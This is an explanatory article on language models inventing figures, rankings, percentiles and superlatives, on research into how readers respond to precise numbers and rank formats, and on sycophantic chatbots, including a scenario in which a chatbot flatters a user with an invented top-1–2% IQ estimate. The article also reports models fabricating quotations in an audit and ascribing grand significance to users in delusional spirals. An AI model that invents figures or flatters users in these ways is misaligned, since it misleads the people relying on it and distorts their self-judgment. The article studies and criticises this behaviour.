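# Fabricated figures, rankings and percentiles in AI-generated text, and how readers and raters respond

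## What counts as an invented figure, rank or superlative

A fabricated quantitative claim is a figure, rank, percentile or superlative that a language model states as fact without any data or source to support it. Language models, the programs that chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on, produce text by predicting what comes next. People use them to draft reports, polish résumés, summarise research and answer questions, and the resulting text is often full of numbers. Many of these numbers are sound, but others appear without anyone having counted, measured or looked anything up.

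Researchers usually treat such claims as one kind of "hallucination", the general name for model output that departs from the facts or from the material the model received. *Benford's Curse* (2025), a study of digit patterns in model output, notes that "numerical hallucination" has no accepted definition and that people use it for miscounting and wrongly copied numbers as well as for invented values. Unlike a miscopied number, an invented one has no original from which it can be corrected.

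Invented numbers appear in ordinary professional work. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), specialists examined AI answers to questions about scholarly papers and found performance metrics and percentage differences that the papers did not support. In *Judging It, Washing It* (2025), models rewrote corporate climate disclosures to make them look greener, and several rewrites contained made-up percentage cuts in emissions despite instructions to keep accuracy unchanged.

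### The forms

All the examples in this table are made up.

| Form | Example | What would have to exist |
|---|---|---|
| Bare figure | "The city has 2,611 independent cafés." | A count, a date and a definition of "independent" |
| Percentage change | "The new system cut support calls by 34 percent." | Counts from before and after, over comparable periods |
| Percentile | "This essay is in the top 5 percent of undergraduate work." | Marks for a defined population of essays |
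| Place in a ranking | "Harlow & Pike is the region's fourth-largest bakery chain." | A full list of chains and a measure of size |
| Unverifiable superlative | "They run the most thoughtful training programme in the industry." | An agreed meaning of "thoughtful", which nobody has |
| Invented scale | "Your argument scores 8.7 out of 10 for originality." | A rubric that gives each score a meaning, and someone who applied it |
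| Statistic credited to a named source | "The Halden Institute found that 41 percent of nurses skip lunch." | The institute, the survey and that result in it |
| Statistic with technical trappings | "Patients recovered 2.4 days sooner (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 3.7)." | A dataset and an analysis that produced the interval |

A superlative belongs in this category even when it contains no digit, since "the best" is a claim to first place. Some superlatives are easy to check, such as "the tallest building in Oslo", but those about qualities with no unit of measurement are harder.

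Crediting a figure to a real organisation adds a second claim, about what that organisation found. *HAD* (2025), a classification of hallucinations, covers this under "fictional attribution", which is invented information about a real person or body that reliable sources can neither confirm nor disprove. *HalluTruthQA-4K* (2026), a collection of labelled answers in Arabic, has a category called "over-specific addition" for detail finer than the evidence allows. For example, if a source gives "several thousand" and the answer gives 2,611, the extra digits make the answer more precise without making it more correct.

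### False, unsupported and unverifiable

"Fabricated" describes where a claim came from, which is separate from whether the claim is true or can be shown to be true. A false claim conflicts with the facts. An unsupported claim is one that the available source or evidence does not back, even if it is true. An unverifiable claim is one that no obtainable evidence could confirm or refute, often because its terms are undefined.

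Suppose a company's brochure says a product has "several thousand users", and a model's summary of the brochure gives the figure as 4,200. The brochure doesn't support that figure, so it is a guess even if the product has exactly 4,200 users. If the product has 3,900 users, the figure is also false. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction in *HalluLens*, a set of tests for hallucination. They judge hallucination against what the model had access to and factual accuracy against the world, and they point out that hallucinated content can be correct.

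Failing to verify a number does not prove it false. The evidence may sit in a file nobody searched, or the checker may have missed it. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They built a program that traces each number in an AI-written research paper to the result file it should have come from, and had people label a sample by hand. The program could not certify 126 of the genuine numerical claims in that sample, but the annotators traced 80 of them to the right result. Annotators could not find six numbers anywhere, but the researchers do not call even these fabricated, because the AI system may have computed the values without saving them.

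*Auditing the Synthetic Memoir* (Renze, 2026) describes an audit of an AI-drafted book of 366 daily scenes from Renze's own life. The audit compared each scene with her records and failed to corroborate 354 of them. Renze calls only 19 of those "fabricated", because the records contradicted them, while the other uncorroborated scenes may have happened without leaving a trace. But the model's documented inputs were a template, two sample days and a daily quotation. On that evidence, most of the other scenes also had no source, even if some happened to be true.

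An unchecked number is still unusable. A reader who cannot find its source has no reason to believe it, but cannot conclude that it is wrong either.

### What a percentile claim needs

Take the sentence "This tool is faster than 87 percent of comparable tools." For it to be true, four things must exist:

- a reference population, meaning a definite list of the tools that count as comparable
- a measure, such as the seconds each tool takes to convert the same 100-page file on the same laptop
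- a distribution, meaning the times of all the tools on the list or of a fair sample of them
- a position, meaning this tool's own time, taken in the same way and placed among the others.

If there are N other tools and k of them are slower, the percentage is 100 × k/N. With ordinary rounding, the smallest group that gives 87 is fifteen other tools, thirteen of them slower (13/15 is 86.7 percent). So the sentence implies that somebody timed at least sixteen tools, including the one it describes. The choice of population matters as much as the timing, because the same tool might beat thirteen of fifteen free tools but only four of fifteen paid ones.

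A writer can claim that a tool is faster than a specific number of comparable converters without having timed or even identified any of them. The number is plausible, but the claim is unverifiable because "comparable" and "faster" could mean almost anything. If the writer names a published speed test of fifteen converters, a reader can check the claim. It is false if the tool beat fewer converters than claimed, and unsupported if the test didn't include the tool. Vague wording protects the claim from being refuted, which is one reason to ask which converters were compared before disputing the number.

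### How a model writes a number

A language model builds text from tokens, short pieces such as a word, part of a word or a few digits. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the process with the longer text. After "This tool is faster than", a number is likely, and after the number, "percent" is likely. "87" may be one token or two, depending on the model.

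The probabilities come from patterns in the training text. If that text repeated a fact many times, such as the boiling point of water, the most likely digits are usually right, and people loosely call this recall. The model still gives every digit some probability when the text did not contain the fact, so it produces a number anyway. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts research on the inner workings of models for non-experts, includes a quiz question whose correct answer is that a model generates false statements the same way it generates true ones, by predicting likely text. Skewed training text can also bias the digits, and *Benford's Curse* links some wrong numbers to the uneven frequency of digits in that text.

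Many current systems can also search the web or run code, so a number in their text can come from a real source. The model still has to write the sentence containing the number, and it can copy the number incorrectly. *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (2025) gives the example of a model that writes that the Philippine economy grew 6 percent in 2024, when the World Bank's figure is 5.7 percent. A model may make this kind of error even when it cites the right dataset.

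Asking a model the same question again sometimes exposes a guess. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3, told to answer only if it knew, gave three different wrong dates in three attempts at one question. The paper also shows mathematically that training would produce some such errors even if the training text contained none. Common test scoring also encourages guessing because it gives no credit for "I don't know".

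A reader who sees only one of those three dates cannot tell that the other two exist. The wording does not reveal the problem either. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) documents a working session in which Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, gave accurate tables from a study's result files alongside three unsupported claims about the study's design. One was a ranked list of likely criticisms, based on a structure the model had not checked. The tone was the same throughout, and the researcher caught the problem by noticing inconsistencies and going back to the documents. In *When Auditors Fabricate* (2026), a model was asked to find nonsense phrases that researchers had planted in documents. Given large batches, it returned phrases that appeared in none of the documents, such as "flying pancake", each with a page number and a supposed quotation in the requested table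 format.

### Raters, judges and training

Language models are first trained to predict text. Developers then adjust them using judgments of their output. A human rater scores or compares outputs, for instance by picking the better of two replies. A model judge is a language model that does the same job faster and at lower cost. Preference training means training a model to produce outputs that raters, or a model imitating them, score highly. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People cannot rate millions of replies, so developers commonly train a reward model to predict the raters' judgments and use its scores to guide the rest of the training.

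A rater who does not look up a number can reward it only for the impression it makes. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues on this basis that preference training favours whatever looks like knowledge. It illustrates this with an October 2024 transcript in which a commercial chatbot said it was 3:47 PM in Tokyo and then apologised, but a single transcript cannot show that training caused the behaviour.

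Instead of guessing, a model can abstain, which means declining to give an answer or figure, for example by replying "I don't know". Abstaining more often can also mean fewer correct answers. On the short factual questions in *HalluLens*, Llama-3.1-405B declined 57 percent of the questions, and 27 percent of the answers it did give were wrong. GPT-4o declined only 4 percent and got 45 percent of its answers wrong, but it answered more questions correctly overall (53 percent of all questions, against 32 percent for Llama). Both models date from 2024, but the trade-off is general.

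A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often its statements are correct. If it attaches "90 percent sure" to a hundred statements and about ninety are true, it is well calibrated at that level. The model writes the confidence figure token by token, so that figure needs checking like any other. *PatchLens* illustrates this in its quiz with the sentence "I am 99% sure that the Eiffel Tower is in Berlin."

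### How often generated text contains unsupported numbers

Invented citations are comparatively easy to count, since the only check needed is whether the cited paper exists. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) estimates that four collections of scientific papers contained 146,932 invented citations for 2025. Counting unsupported numbers requires comparing each one with a source, and only a few studies have done it.

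In *Provenance Before Prose* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026), two models wrote short summaries of clinical trials from evidence the researchers supplied. Of 800 summaries written without special controls, 47 (5.9 percent) contained a statistical result absent from that evidence. An automatic check had flagged 213, more than four times as many, but inspection showed that 149 of those were harmless mismatches and 17 were errors in reading the text.

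AI-written reports look much worse when the model does its own research. *Nomad* (2026) used a program to search each report's sources for the numbers in the report. The program found support for 11 to 21 percent of the numbers from GPT Researcher, an open-source tool, 22 to 33 percent from OpenAI's o3-deep-research, and 76 to 84 percent from Nomad, the system the paper introduces. These figures need caution because the models are from 2025 and the researchers were testing their own product. On their other measure, which gives partial credit for numbers found further from the claim, o3-deep-research scores 65 to 78 out of 100 and Nomad scores 60 to 68, which is hard to reconcile with the wide gap in the first measure. The low percentages probably reflect how the systems cite sources as much as how often they invent numbers.

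Alfaqeeh and colleagues checked 211 numerical claims from AI-written research papers. Of these, 158 traced to the right result, 47 belonged to a different experiment, statistic or run, and 6 appeared nowhere. The sample deliberately favoured numbers that the program had certified, so these counts don't show how common each outcome was. After correction for this, roughly seven in ten numbers in the held-out papers were traceable, and about four-fifths of the unsupported ones were real values in the wrong place rather than inventions.

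The largest count comes from *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* (Luo, Gong and colleagues, 2026), which checked 77,272 claims of every kind in 1,440 company memos against official filings. The filings contradicted between 1.2 and 1.8 percent of claims, depending on the system, and could not settle another 5 to 11 percent. Most contradictions were wrong numerical values, which occurred in about one claim in a hundred. Even at these low rates, 37 to 41 percent of memos had at least one contradicted claim. If each of n claims had an independent chance p of being wrong, the chance of at least one error would be 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, or about 47 percent for 53 claims at 1.2 percent. The observed share is a little lower because errors cluster.

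Other recent figures relate to numbers only loosely. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) found hallucinations in 31 percent of 800 real chatbot exchanges and in 60 percent of those about mathematics and numbers, but the second rate covers every kind of hallucination in that topic, including miscalculations. *FactNet* (2026) classed 24 percent of GPT-4o's wrong answers as distorted values, which doesn't show how often such values appear in its text overall. No published rate appears to exist for percentiles, rankings and superlatives in everyday chatbot replies, where there is usually no source to compare against.

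## How people respond to precise numbers and rank claims

When readers cannot check a number, its form affects how far they trust it. Psychologists and marketing researchers have studied this for years, mostly with trivia questions, forecasts and advertisements unrelated to AI.

### Extra digits and apparent confidence

In "Show Me the Numbers" (2014), Alexandra Jerez-Fernandez, Ashley Angulo and Daniel Oppenheimer tested whether people take extra digits as a sign of confidence. InvestmentNews' *More precise numbers = more investment confidence* describes both experiments. In the first, 187 undergraduates read other people's answers to ten questions and estimated how confident each person had been. Some answers were precise, such as "2,611 miles", and others were round, such as "2,600 miles". The students judged the people who gave precise answers to be more confident.

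In the second experiment, 163 paid participants guessed the prices of various items, as on the television show *The Price Is Right*. They saw suggestions from audience members, some round ($60) and some not ($63), and chose who would advise them in later rounds. They preferred the people who gave unrounded prices. The Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me* stresses that these results concern perceived confidence, not real expertise.

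When a person gives an unrounded number, a listener can reasonably infer that the speaker knows the exact figure. If someone rounds to the nearest hundred, "2,600 miles" fits any distance from 2,550 to 2,649, while "2,611 miles" fits only one. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a review of how people and language models express doubt, explains that speakers round when they don't know the exact value or when the listener doesn't need it. Welsh, Navarro and Begg analysed estimates that people made under uncertainty and found that those with more significant figures tended to be more accurate. The number of figures also held information that the people's own confidence ratings did not. Precision is a less reliable sign of knowledge in AI text, because a model can produce exact digits with no knowledge behind them.

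Even the choice between a digit and a word affects how people respond to a number. Romero, Craig and colleagues (2024), in *Are "10 Grams of Protein" Better than "Ten Grams of Protein"?*, compared equally precise claims, such as "5 hours" and "five hours" of battery life. Across six experiments, two online advertising campaigns and a large existing dataset, consumers responded better to digits. The researchers attribute this to digits feeling like the right way to present numerical information. The effect was stronger when the source had low credibility.

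### Ranks and percentages

A rank means little without the size of the group, but readers give that size too little weight. In *Format Neglect*, Sevilla, Isaac and Bagchi (2018) ran five experiments on mathematically equivalent claims in different formats. In a set of N products, "top r" means the same as "top 100 × r/N percent", so the percentage is the larger number when the set has fewer than 100 products and the smaller number when it has more.

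| Products in the set | As a rank | As a percentage | Wording that readers favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | top 10 | top 20 percent | "top 10" |
| 100 | top 10 | top 10 percent | no difference expected |
| 500 | top 50 | top 10 percent | "top 10 percent" |
| 5,309 | top 1,062 | top 20 percent | "top 20 percent" |

Participants responded better to the wording with the smaller number. The researchers call this "format neglect", because people rely on the number they see and don't adjust enough for what it counts. *Before You Share Your Company's Ranking, Read This* (2018), their summary for marketers, also reports a test in a cheese shop. A cheese ranked among 2,024 competitors sold 35 percent more when the sign gave its place as a percentage than when it gave a rank. A test of one cheese in one shop is weak evidence for the size of the effect, but it suggests that the effect extends to real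 purchases.

A high rank in a large population therefore sounds more flattering as a percentage. If a chatbot tells a user they are in the top 2% of a million people, that sounds much more impressive than the equivalent "top 20,000".

The length of a list distorts judgments even when both claims use ranks. *How rank position and list length shape people's evaluations* (Barnea, Moon and Silverman, 2026) reports eight preregistered experiments. Participants preferred to hire someone who came 3rd of 12 employees over someone who came 6th of 24, although 3/12 and 6/24 are both 25 percent. Bocconi University's *Second out of 8 or Fourth out of 16?* adds that the experiments had more than 4,400 participants and that managers with hiring experience showed the same preference. In one experiment, most people choosing between two identical black pens took the one described as 2nd of 8 over the one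 described as 4th of 16. With reusable water bottles, participants preferred the option from the shorter list even though its percentile was worse.

Barnea and colleagues explain this preference by saying that people notice an option's distance from the top more than the number of options below it. Second place is one step from first, and fourth place is three steps away. The preference weakened when the researchers drew attention to how many options ranked below each one. Managers who saw percentiles instead of ranks no longer favoured the person from the smaller group.

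Poets&Quants' *Revisiting the Psychology of Rankings* (2024) describes research by Vivian Lee, Fengyan Cai and Rajesh Bagchi in which an item with the same rank seemed better on a longer list. Second of twenty should therefore look better than second of three, which is the correct judgment. People take list length into account when the rank stays the same, but they give too much weight to the rank when both change. If a claim leaves out the length of the list, readers can't make even this partial correction.

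### Round cut-offs and vague praise

Advertisers often give a tier, such as "one of the 10 best", instead of an exact rank. Isaac, Brough and Grayson (2016), in *Is Top 10 Better than Top 9?*, found that people rated a bank higher when it was advertised as one of the 10 best than as one of the 9 best, even though the latter is the stronger claim and precise answers suggest confidence. They showed 284 Americans an advertisement for a real bank that does not operate in the United States, and analysed the ratings of the 223 who passed an attention check. On a scale from 0 to 100, the bank's average rating was 77 as one of the 10 best in Eastern Europe, 65 as one of the 9 best, 57 as the 9th best and 53 with no ranking.

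The researchers suggest that readers judge the claim in two stages. Readers first notice that the bank belongs to an elite group, and if the cut-off is a familiar round number, they usually stop there. An unusual cut-off such as 9 makes them wonder where the bank stands within the group. They tend to guess that it ranks near the bottom, because they assume an advertiser with a better rank would have claimed "top 5".

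Two further experiments support this account. In one, participants rated a fictional university 62 when its advertisement said it was in the top 100 and 51 when it said top 92. When they had to guess the university's exact rank before rating it, the scores were 49 and 50. In the other, the advantage of "top 100" disappeared when participants saw a campsite's advertisement for only two seconds, which suggests that readers need time to become suspicious of an unusual number.

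The last experiment compared five versions of an advertisement for a fictional bank:

| Wording | Average rating (0 to 100) |
|---|---|
| one of the best banks in the nation | 64 |
| one of the 50 best | 62 |
| no ranking mentioned | 55 |
| one of the 47 best | 52 |
| the 47th best | 44 |

The vaguest claim, a superlative with no number, did as well as the round tier and better than either claim that used 47. It gave readers no figure to question. All four rankings were attributed to a named publication, so the study did not test unsourced praise. The groups were small, with about 40 to 50 people each, but the advantage of round cut-offs also appeared in the team's earlier experiments.

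*The Top-Ten Effect* (Isaac and Schindler, 2014) found in six studies that people mentally divide long rankings into groups at round numbers and exaggerate the differences at the boundaries. Tenth and eleventh place, for example, can look further apart than they are.

Comparing claims side by side reduces some of these errors. Students who saw an advertisement for only one ski resort were willing to pay an average of $66 for a lift ticket if the resort was "top 20" and $60 if it was "top 19". Students who saw both advertisements were willing to pay about $64 for each. But the preference for shorter lists persisted in direct comparisons.

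### When precision lowers belief

Extra digits can also make a number less believable. Witteman, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues (2011), in *Risk Estimates From an Online Risk Calculator Are More Believable and Recalled*, asked 3,422 American adults to imagine using a website that estimates the lifetime risk of kidney cancer. The site gave each person a randomly assigned figure close to 2 percent, with zero to three decimal places (2, 2.1, 2.13 or 2.133 in one version, and 2, 1.9, 1.87 or 1.867 in the other).

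The share of people who rated the whole number highly believable was 7 to 10 percentage points larger than the share for the figures with decimals. The effect on average ratings was tiny, and the number of decimals explained about 0.3 percent of the variation. Decimals had a larger effect on memory. The odds of recalling the risk even roughly were 30 to 39 percent lower when the figure had decimals. When participants compared two of the figures directly, large majorities saw no difference between them.

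This experiment came before *Show Me the Numbers* and asked a different question, so it is not a failed replication. A person can think that a speaker sounds confident and still doubt what the speaker says. The subject matters too, because anyone can measure a distance to the nearest mile, but nobody can know a person's lifetime cancer risk to a thousandth of a percentage point. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, a review, describes a "congruence principle", by which the precision of an estimate should match the uncertainty of the outcome. A speaker who gives a single exact prediction for something that nobody can calculate loses credibility. *The Power and Peril of Precise vs. Round Health Message Interventions* gives another possible reason, that people like round numbers because they are easier to process. The kidney cancer experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

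Readers also differ in how they interpret confidence. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* (Palmeira and Heath, 2025) used the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles with tempting wrong answers, to measure how readily people question their first thought. Less reflective participants took high confidence as a sign of expertise, while more reflective ones tended to take it as a sign of incompetence unless the situation itself seemed certain. Advisers also seemed more expert when their confidence varied between predictions, even if it was lower on average. The experiments varied stated confidence, not the number of digits, so they apply to precise numbers only to the extent that readers take precision for confidence.

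Oppenheimer told InvestmentNews that more specific claims are easier to get wrong, and pointed to legal research suggesting that people become sceptical of someone who was confident but mistaken. The review of uncertainty communication likewise concludes that confidence backfires when people learn how accurate the speaker was.

Even so, forecasters who turn out to be wrong can keep more credibility if they gave a number. In *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, Collins and Mandel (2019) tried to replicate earlier findings that forecasters keep more credibility when they give probabilities as numbers rather than words. In their first experiment, 258 participants read about a financial adviser's forecast for a stock. The adviser called a large rise "unlikely" or gave it "about a 20% chance", and participants imagined that they had not invested. If the stock then rose,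 they found the adviser who had given the number more credible, by nearly one standard deviation. If it fell, they found the adviser who had said "unlikely" more credible, by 0.8 standard deviations. When the adviser had called a rise "likely" or given it "about a 70% chance", the format made no difference.

The earlier finding held up only in the situation where it was first found. Collins and Mandel think this is because "unlikely" reads as advice not to buy, while "a 20% chance" leaves the decision more open. An adviser who seems to have recommended something gets more of the blame or credit for the result.

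### Adding a range to a number

A writer who is unsure of a number can say so by adding a range. Gaertig and Simmons (2023) tested whether a range makes people less willing to follow advice, as it should if they simply prefer confident advisers. Their 12 preregistered studies had 17,615 participants, most of whom predicted the results of upcoming sports games. They then saw a forecast from a statistical model or a human adviser and, in most of the studies, chose which prediction to submit for a cash bonus. Some saw only a best guess, such as 45 total points in a football game. Others saw the same guess and were also told there was a 75 percent chance that the total would fall between 30 and 60.

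The range made people slightly more likely to follow the forecast, by about 3 percentage points in the sports studies. The difference was in the same direction in 11 of the 12 studies, although it was not always statistically significant. Gaertig and Simmons acknowledge earlier research in which people preferred advisers who gave more precise estimates. Their studies do not directly contradict that research, because both groups saw the same best guess, given as an exact number.

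In one of the baseball studies, the researchers deliberately made some participants' forecasts worse by adding random errors. The effect of adding a range did not differ reliably between good and bad advice. A range can therefore make a poor estimate more persuasive too, which matters because a language model can write a "95% confidence interval" without any data behind it.

In a multi-country experiment reported in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, people rated a message's numbers as slightly less trustworthy when it stated the uncertainty. Trust fell by about 0.11 standard deviations when the uncertainty was given as numbers and 0.19 when it was given in words. The experiment measured trust, not whether people acted on the number, which may be why its result differs from that of the sports studies, though the effect was small in both.

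### Readers who do not suspect invention

Some of the numbers in these experiments were invented. The "International Bank Review" that ranked the Eastern European bank did not exist, and the kidney cancer risks were random. People still responded to them, so an invented figure can influence a reader who believes it is real.

The experiments cannot show how people respond when they know that the writer might have made a number up, because participants rarely had any reason to suspect this. Most also saw a single claim with little context. Someone using a chatbot may have heard that such systems invent facts, and can ask where a figure came from. They might therefore discount every number, or only the strange-looking ones. But distrust may not be enough to protect them, since in the experiments by Romero and colleagues, digits had their strongest effect when the source had low credibility.

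## A chatbot tells a user they are in the top two percent

An invented number can also be about the reader, who may well want it to be true. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested how people react to one such case. In the scenario, a user asks a chatbot to guess their IQ from past conversations and compare it with the general population, and asks for honesty and "no flattery". The chatbot puts their IQ at 130 to 140, in "the top 1–2%" of people, and says they show traits of strategic thinkers and innovators. It admits that this is only an approximation based on text, but still calls the result impressive and offers to help them "optimize" their cognitive strengths.

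In a neutral version of the reply, the chatbot declines to give an estimate. It explains that it has no test results or data about other users and that language alone is not a reliable guide to intelligence. It offers to discuss the user's style of reasoning instead.

### Correct arithmetic on an invented score

Test designers scale IQ scores so that the average is 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 15. The scores roughly follow a bell curve, so a score can be converted into a rank. A score of x is z = (x − 100)/15 standard deviations above average, and the share of people who score at least x is 1 − Φ(z), where Φ(z) is the share of the bell curve below z.

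| IQ | Standard deviations above average | Share scoring at least this high | Roughly one person in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 50 percent | 2 |
| 115 | 1 | 15.9 percent | 6 |
| 130 | 2 | 2.3 percent | 44 |
| 135 | 2.33 | 1.0 percent | 102 |
| 140 | 2.67 | 0.4 percent | 261 |

An IQ of 130 to 140 therefore means the top 0.4 to 2.3 percent. "Top 1–2%" fits scores of about 131 to 135, so the chatbot's conversion is roughly right.

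This claim has three of the four things a percentile claim needs. The chatbot made up the fourth, the user's score. A careful reader who checks the percentage against the IQ will find they agree, and may trust the reply more as a result. But "IQ 95, the top 63 percent" would be just as consistent. The check only shows that the rank follows from the score, not where the score came from.

The estimate is also unlikely to be true of a randomly chosen person, because only about 19 people in 1,000 have an IQ between 130 and 140. People who ask chatbots about their IQ may differ from the general population, but the chatbot cannot determine how.

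Writing carries some information about a person's abilities, so an IQ estimate based on text need not be a pure guess, but it could not justify a range of only ten points. Suppose judgments of people's writing had a correlation of 0.5 with their IQ scores (a made-up value). People whose writing just made the top 1 percent, at 2.33 standard deviations above average, would have an expected IQ of 100 + 0.5 × 2.33 × 15, or about 117. Their scores would vary around that value with a standard deviation of 15 × √(1 − 0.5²), or 13 points, so 95 percent of them would score between about 92 and 143. Narrowing that range to ten points would require a correlation above 0.98.

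The user could check the unsupported estimate by taking a proper IQ test, but no test could settle whether they have the traits of "innovators".

### What the participants noticed

Shi and colleagues recruited 34 people aged 18 to 29 through a social media advertisement that did not mention manipulation. All had used a chatbot at least five times in the past month. In video interviews lasting 60 to 90 minutes, participants compared two replies in each of eleven scenarios. One reply was neutral, and the other contained an "LLM dark pattern", the researchers' term for manipulative or deceptive behaviour that steers users towards beliefs or choices they might not otherwise adopt. Participants discussed whether the replies were manipulative, which they preferred and who was responsible.

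Half of the participants (17 of 34) recognised the flattery as manipulative. With such a small sample, the share among similar people could plausibly be anywhere from a third to two-thirds. Far more participants recognised manipulation when a chatbot promoted Amazon products (31) or posed as a licensed counsellor (29).

Participants who missed the flattery often took the compliments as sincere politeness, because they expected a chatbot to be nice. One, who rated her understanding of AI at 1 out of 5, said she would "immediately assume that the AI is right" and believe she was in the top 1–2 percent. Her low rating may not explain her answer, since the researchers saw no clear link between self-rated AI literacy and recognizing the flattery. Six participants thought the user was responsible for the outcome, and one of them blamed users for trusting the chatbot blindly.

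Recognition is probably lower in everyday use, where users don't see a neutral reply alongside the flattering one and aren't asked about manipulation. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), participants solved problems with two chatbots, one of which was much more sycophantic, or inclined to agree with users and tell them what they wanted to hear. The vast majority could not tell the two apart. One participant explained that people absorbed in a task don't notice. Many remembered real chatbots giving inconsistent answers to keep agreeing with them, but a user who asks for an IQ estimate only once sees no such inconsistency.

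### Why 17 became 25

Shi and colleagues report that 8 of 25 participants (32 percent) preferred the flattering reply even after recognising the manipulation. They do not explain why this figure is out of 25 when only 17 people had recognised it.

The most likely explanation is that the 25 include people who recognised the flattery only after some help. Participants who saw nothing manipulative received a definition before they gave their preference. One participant said she would not have noticed the manipulation if nobody had pointed it out, yet the researchers quote her among those who accepted the flattery after recognising it. The same gap appears across the whole study, where participants recognised an average of 7.5 of the eleven patterns, or about 255 cases in total, but the preference results cover 310.

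If the 25 are the original 17 plus eight late recognisers, the 32 percent does not measure how many people like flattery they have spotted for themselves. The eight who preferred the flattering reply could all be late recognisers or all come from the original 17, so the share among those 17 could be anywhere from 0 to 47 percent. The result also leaves out the preferences of the other nine participants, so overall between 8 and 17 of the 34 preferred the flattering reply.

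The participant who noticed the manipulation only after it was pointed out said she wanted "an exact number rather than a vague answer". She knew the praise was inflated and did not entirely believe the estimate, but found a definite compliment more satisfying than a cautious refusal. Another participant complained that the reply was "just flattery", but also called such flattery manipulation "just not in a bad way". Both reactions show that people can enjoy a claim without fully believing it, which researchers would miss if they asked only which reply people preferred.

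### Flattery without a rank

People can come to think more highly of themselves even when a chatbot gives them no rank. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 3,285 participants in total, reported in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. Hedrih (2026) describes their design in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first experiment, participants discussed gun control with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. The researchers instructed the chatbot to validate some participants' views and question others'. For a third group, the chatbot had no special instructions, and a control group talked to it about cats and dogs.

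The second experiment used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. The third used GPT-5, Claude and Gemini, and tested whether the effects came from validation or from one-sided facts.

Conversations with sycophantic chatbots increased people's belief that they were better than average on desirable traits such as intelligence and empathy. "Better than average" is a rough percentile claim that participants made about themselves. The chatbots had supported their political views, which is not evidence of either trait. Hedrih reports the direction of the change but not its size, so the result doesn't establish whether an explicit rank would have a larger effect.

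Participants also saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. If people carry this impression over to questions about themselves, they may take a flattering IQ estimate as a neutral measurement.

Other studies found that people often choose validation. Fortune (2026) reports that most of the about 2,400 participants in a Stanford study preferred the flattering chatbot. The number who said they were likely to use it again was 13 percent higher than for the non-flattering one. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) found that most participants chose sycophantic AI over more balanced alternatives when discussing personal problems. They chose it because the conversation was easy and they felt understood, not because they thought the advice was better.

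Only about a third of the 25 participants in the IQ scenario preferred the flattering reply. They had just discussed whether it was manipulative, which may have made it less appealing. An IQ estimate also differs from personal advice, so the percentages for the two are not directly comparable.

Some users dislike flattery even without a researcher pointing it out. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examined online discussions in which many users called flattery irritating and said it made the chatbot less efficient and less credible. About 0.26 percent of users worried that it gave people an inflated sense of their own importance. This figure measures how often people raised the concern, not how often the harm occurred, and users who believe the praise have little reason to complain.

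### Grand claims in harmful conversations

Flattery of this kind became a public issue in April 2025, when OpenAI released a GPT-4o-based ChatGPT update and users complained about its excessive praise. Within days, the company went back to an earlier version. DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens* links the problem partly to preference training. In the article, former OpenAI board member Helen Toner says users like being told they are great, so developers can easily go too far.

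ChatGPT continued to flatter users after the rollback. The next month, a user named Allan Brooks asked it about the number pi, and in the conversation that followed it told him he was moving into "uncharted, mind-expanding territory".

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who said, or whose families said, that chatbot use had harmed them psychologically. All the logs showed signs of delusional thinking. Most of the chats with an identifiable model used GPT-4o.

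The researchers used another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, to label the messages. It marked 37.5 percent of the chatbots' messages as ascribing "grand significance", meaning historical, cosmic or spiritual importance, to the user or to ideas in the conversation. Ordinary compliments did not count. The figure is an average of the 19 users' rates, so a log with 125 messages counts as much as one with 121,415.

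The measurement is also weak. The researchers had human raters check 20 messages for this label. Gemini had flagged 13 of them, but a majority of the raters agreed with only four. If the same proportion held throughout the logs, the true rate would be about 12 percent, but 13 messages are too few for a reliable correction. The raters also often disagreed with each other, and no message got a unanimous yes. Their agreement was 0.17, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

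Moore and colleagues also found that conversations tended to continue for longer after messages that ascribed grand significance. This correlation does not show that such messages keep people talking, because users who were already absorbed in a conversation may have prompted grander claims.

The published examples contain no invented percentiles, rankings or odds. The closest is a message that called a user's idea the kind of thing that becomes "multibillion-dollar IP" (intellectual property), which gives a rough scale but no exact figure. In other logs, chatbots compared one user to Einstein and another to geniuses. One chatbot told a user that no other human mind had brought it as close to a new form of intelligence, a claim that cannot be verified.

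The researchers are not releasing the full logs, to protect the users' privacy, so the messages they did not quote may contain invented ranks. The examples still show that a chatbot can make extravagant claims about a person without using a precise number.

### Whether the number adds anything to the praise

None of these studies isolates the effect of the number. In the IQ scenario, the flattering reply contains a score, a rank and personal praise, while the neutral reply contains none of these and does not answer the question. People who preferred the flattering reply might have wanted the compliment, the number or just an answer. Rathje and colleagues compared validation with disagreement, not praise with and without a rank. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), an experiment on everyday tasks, used prompts for flattering chatbots that combine agreement, warmth and confidence, so its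 results also cannot show what a number would add.

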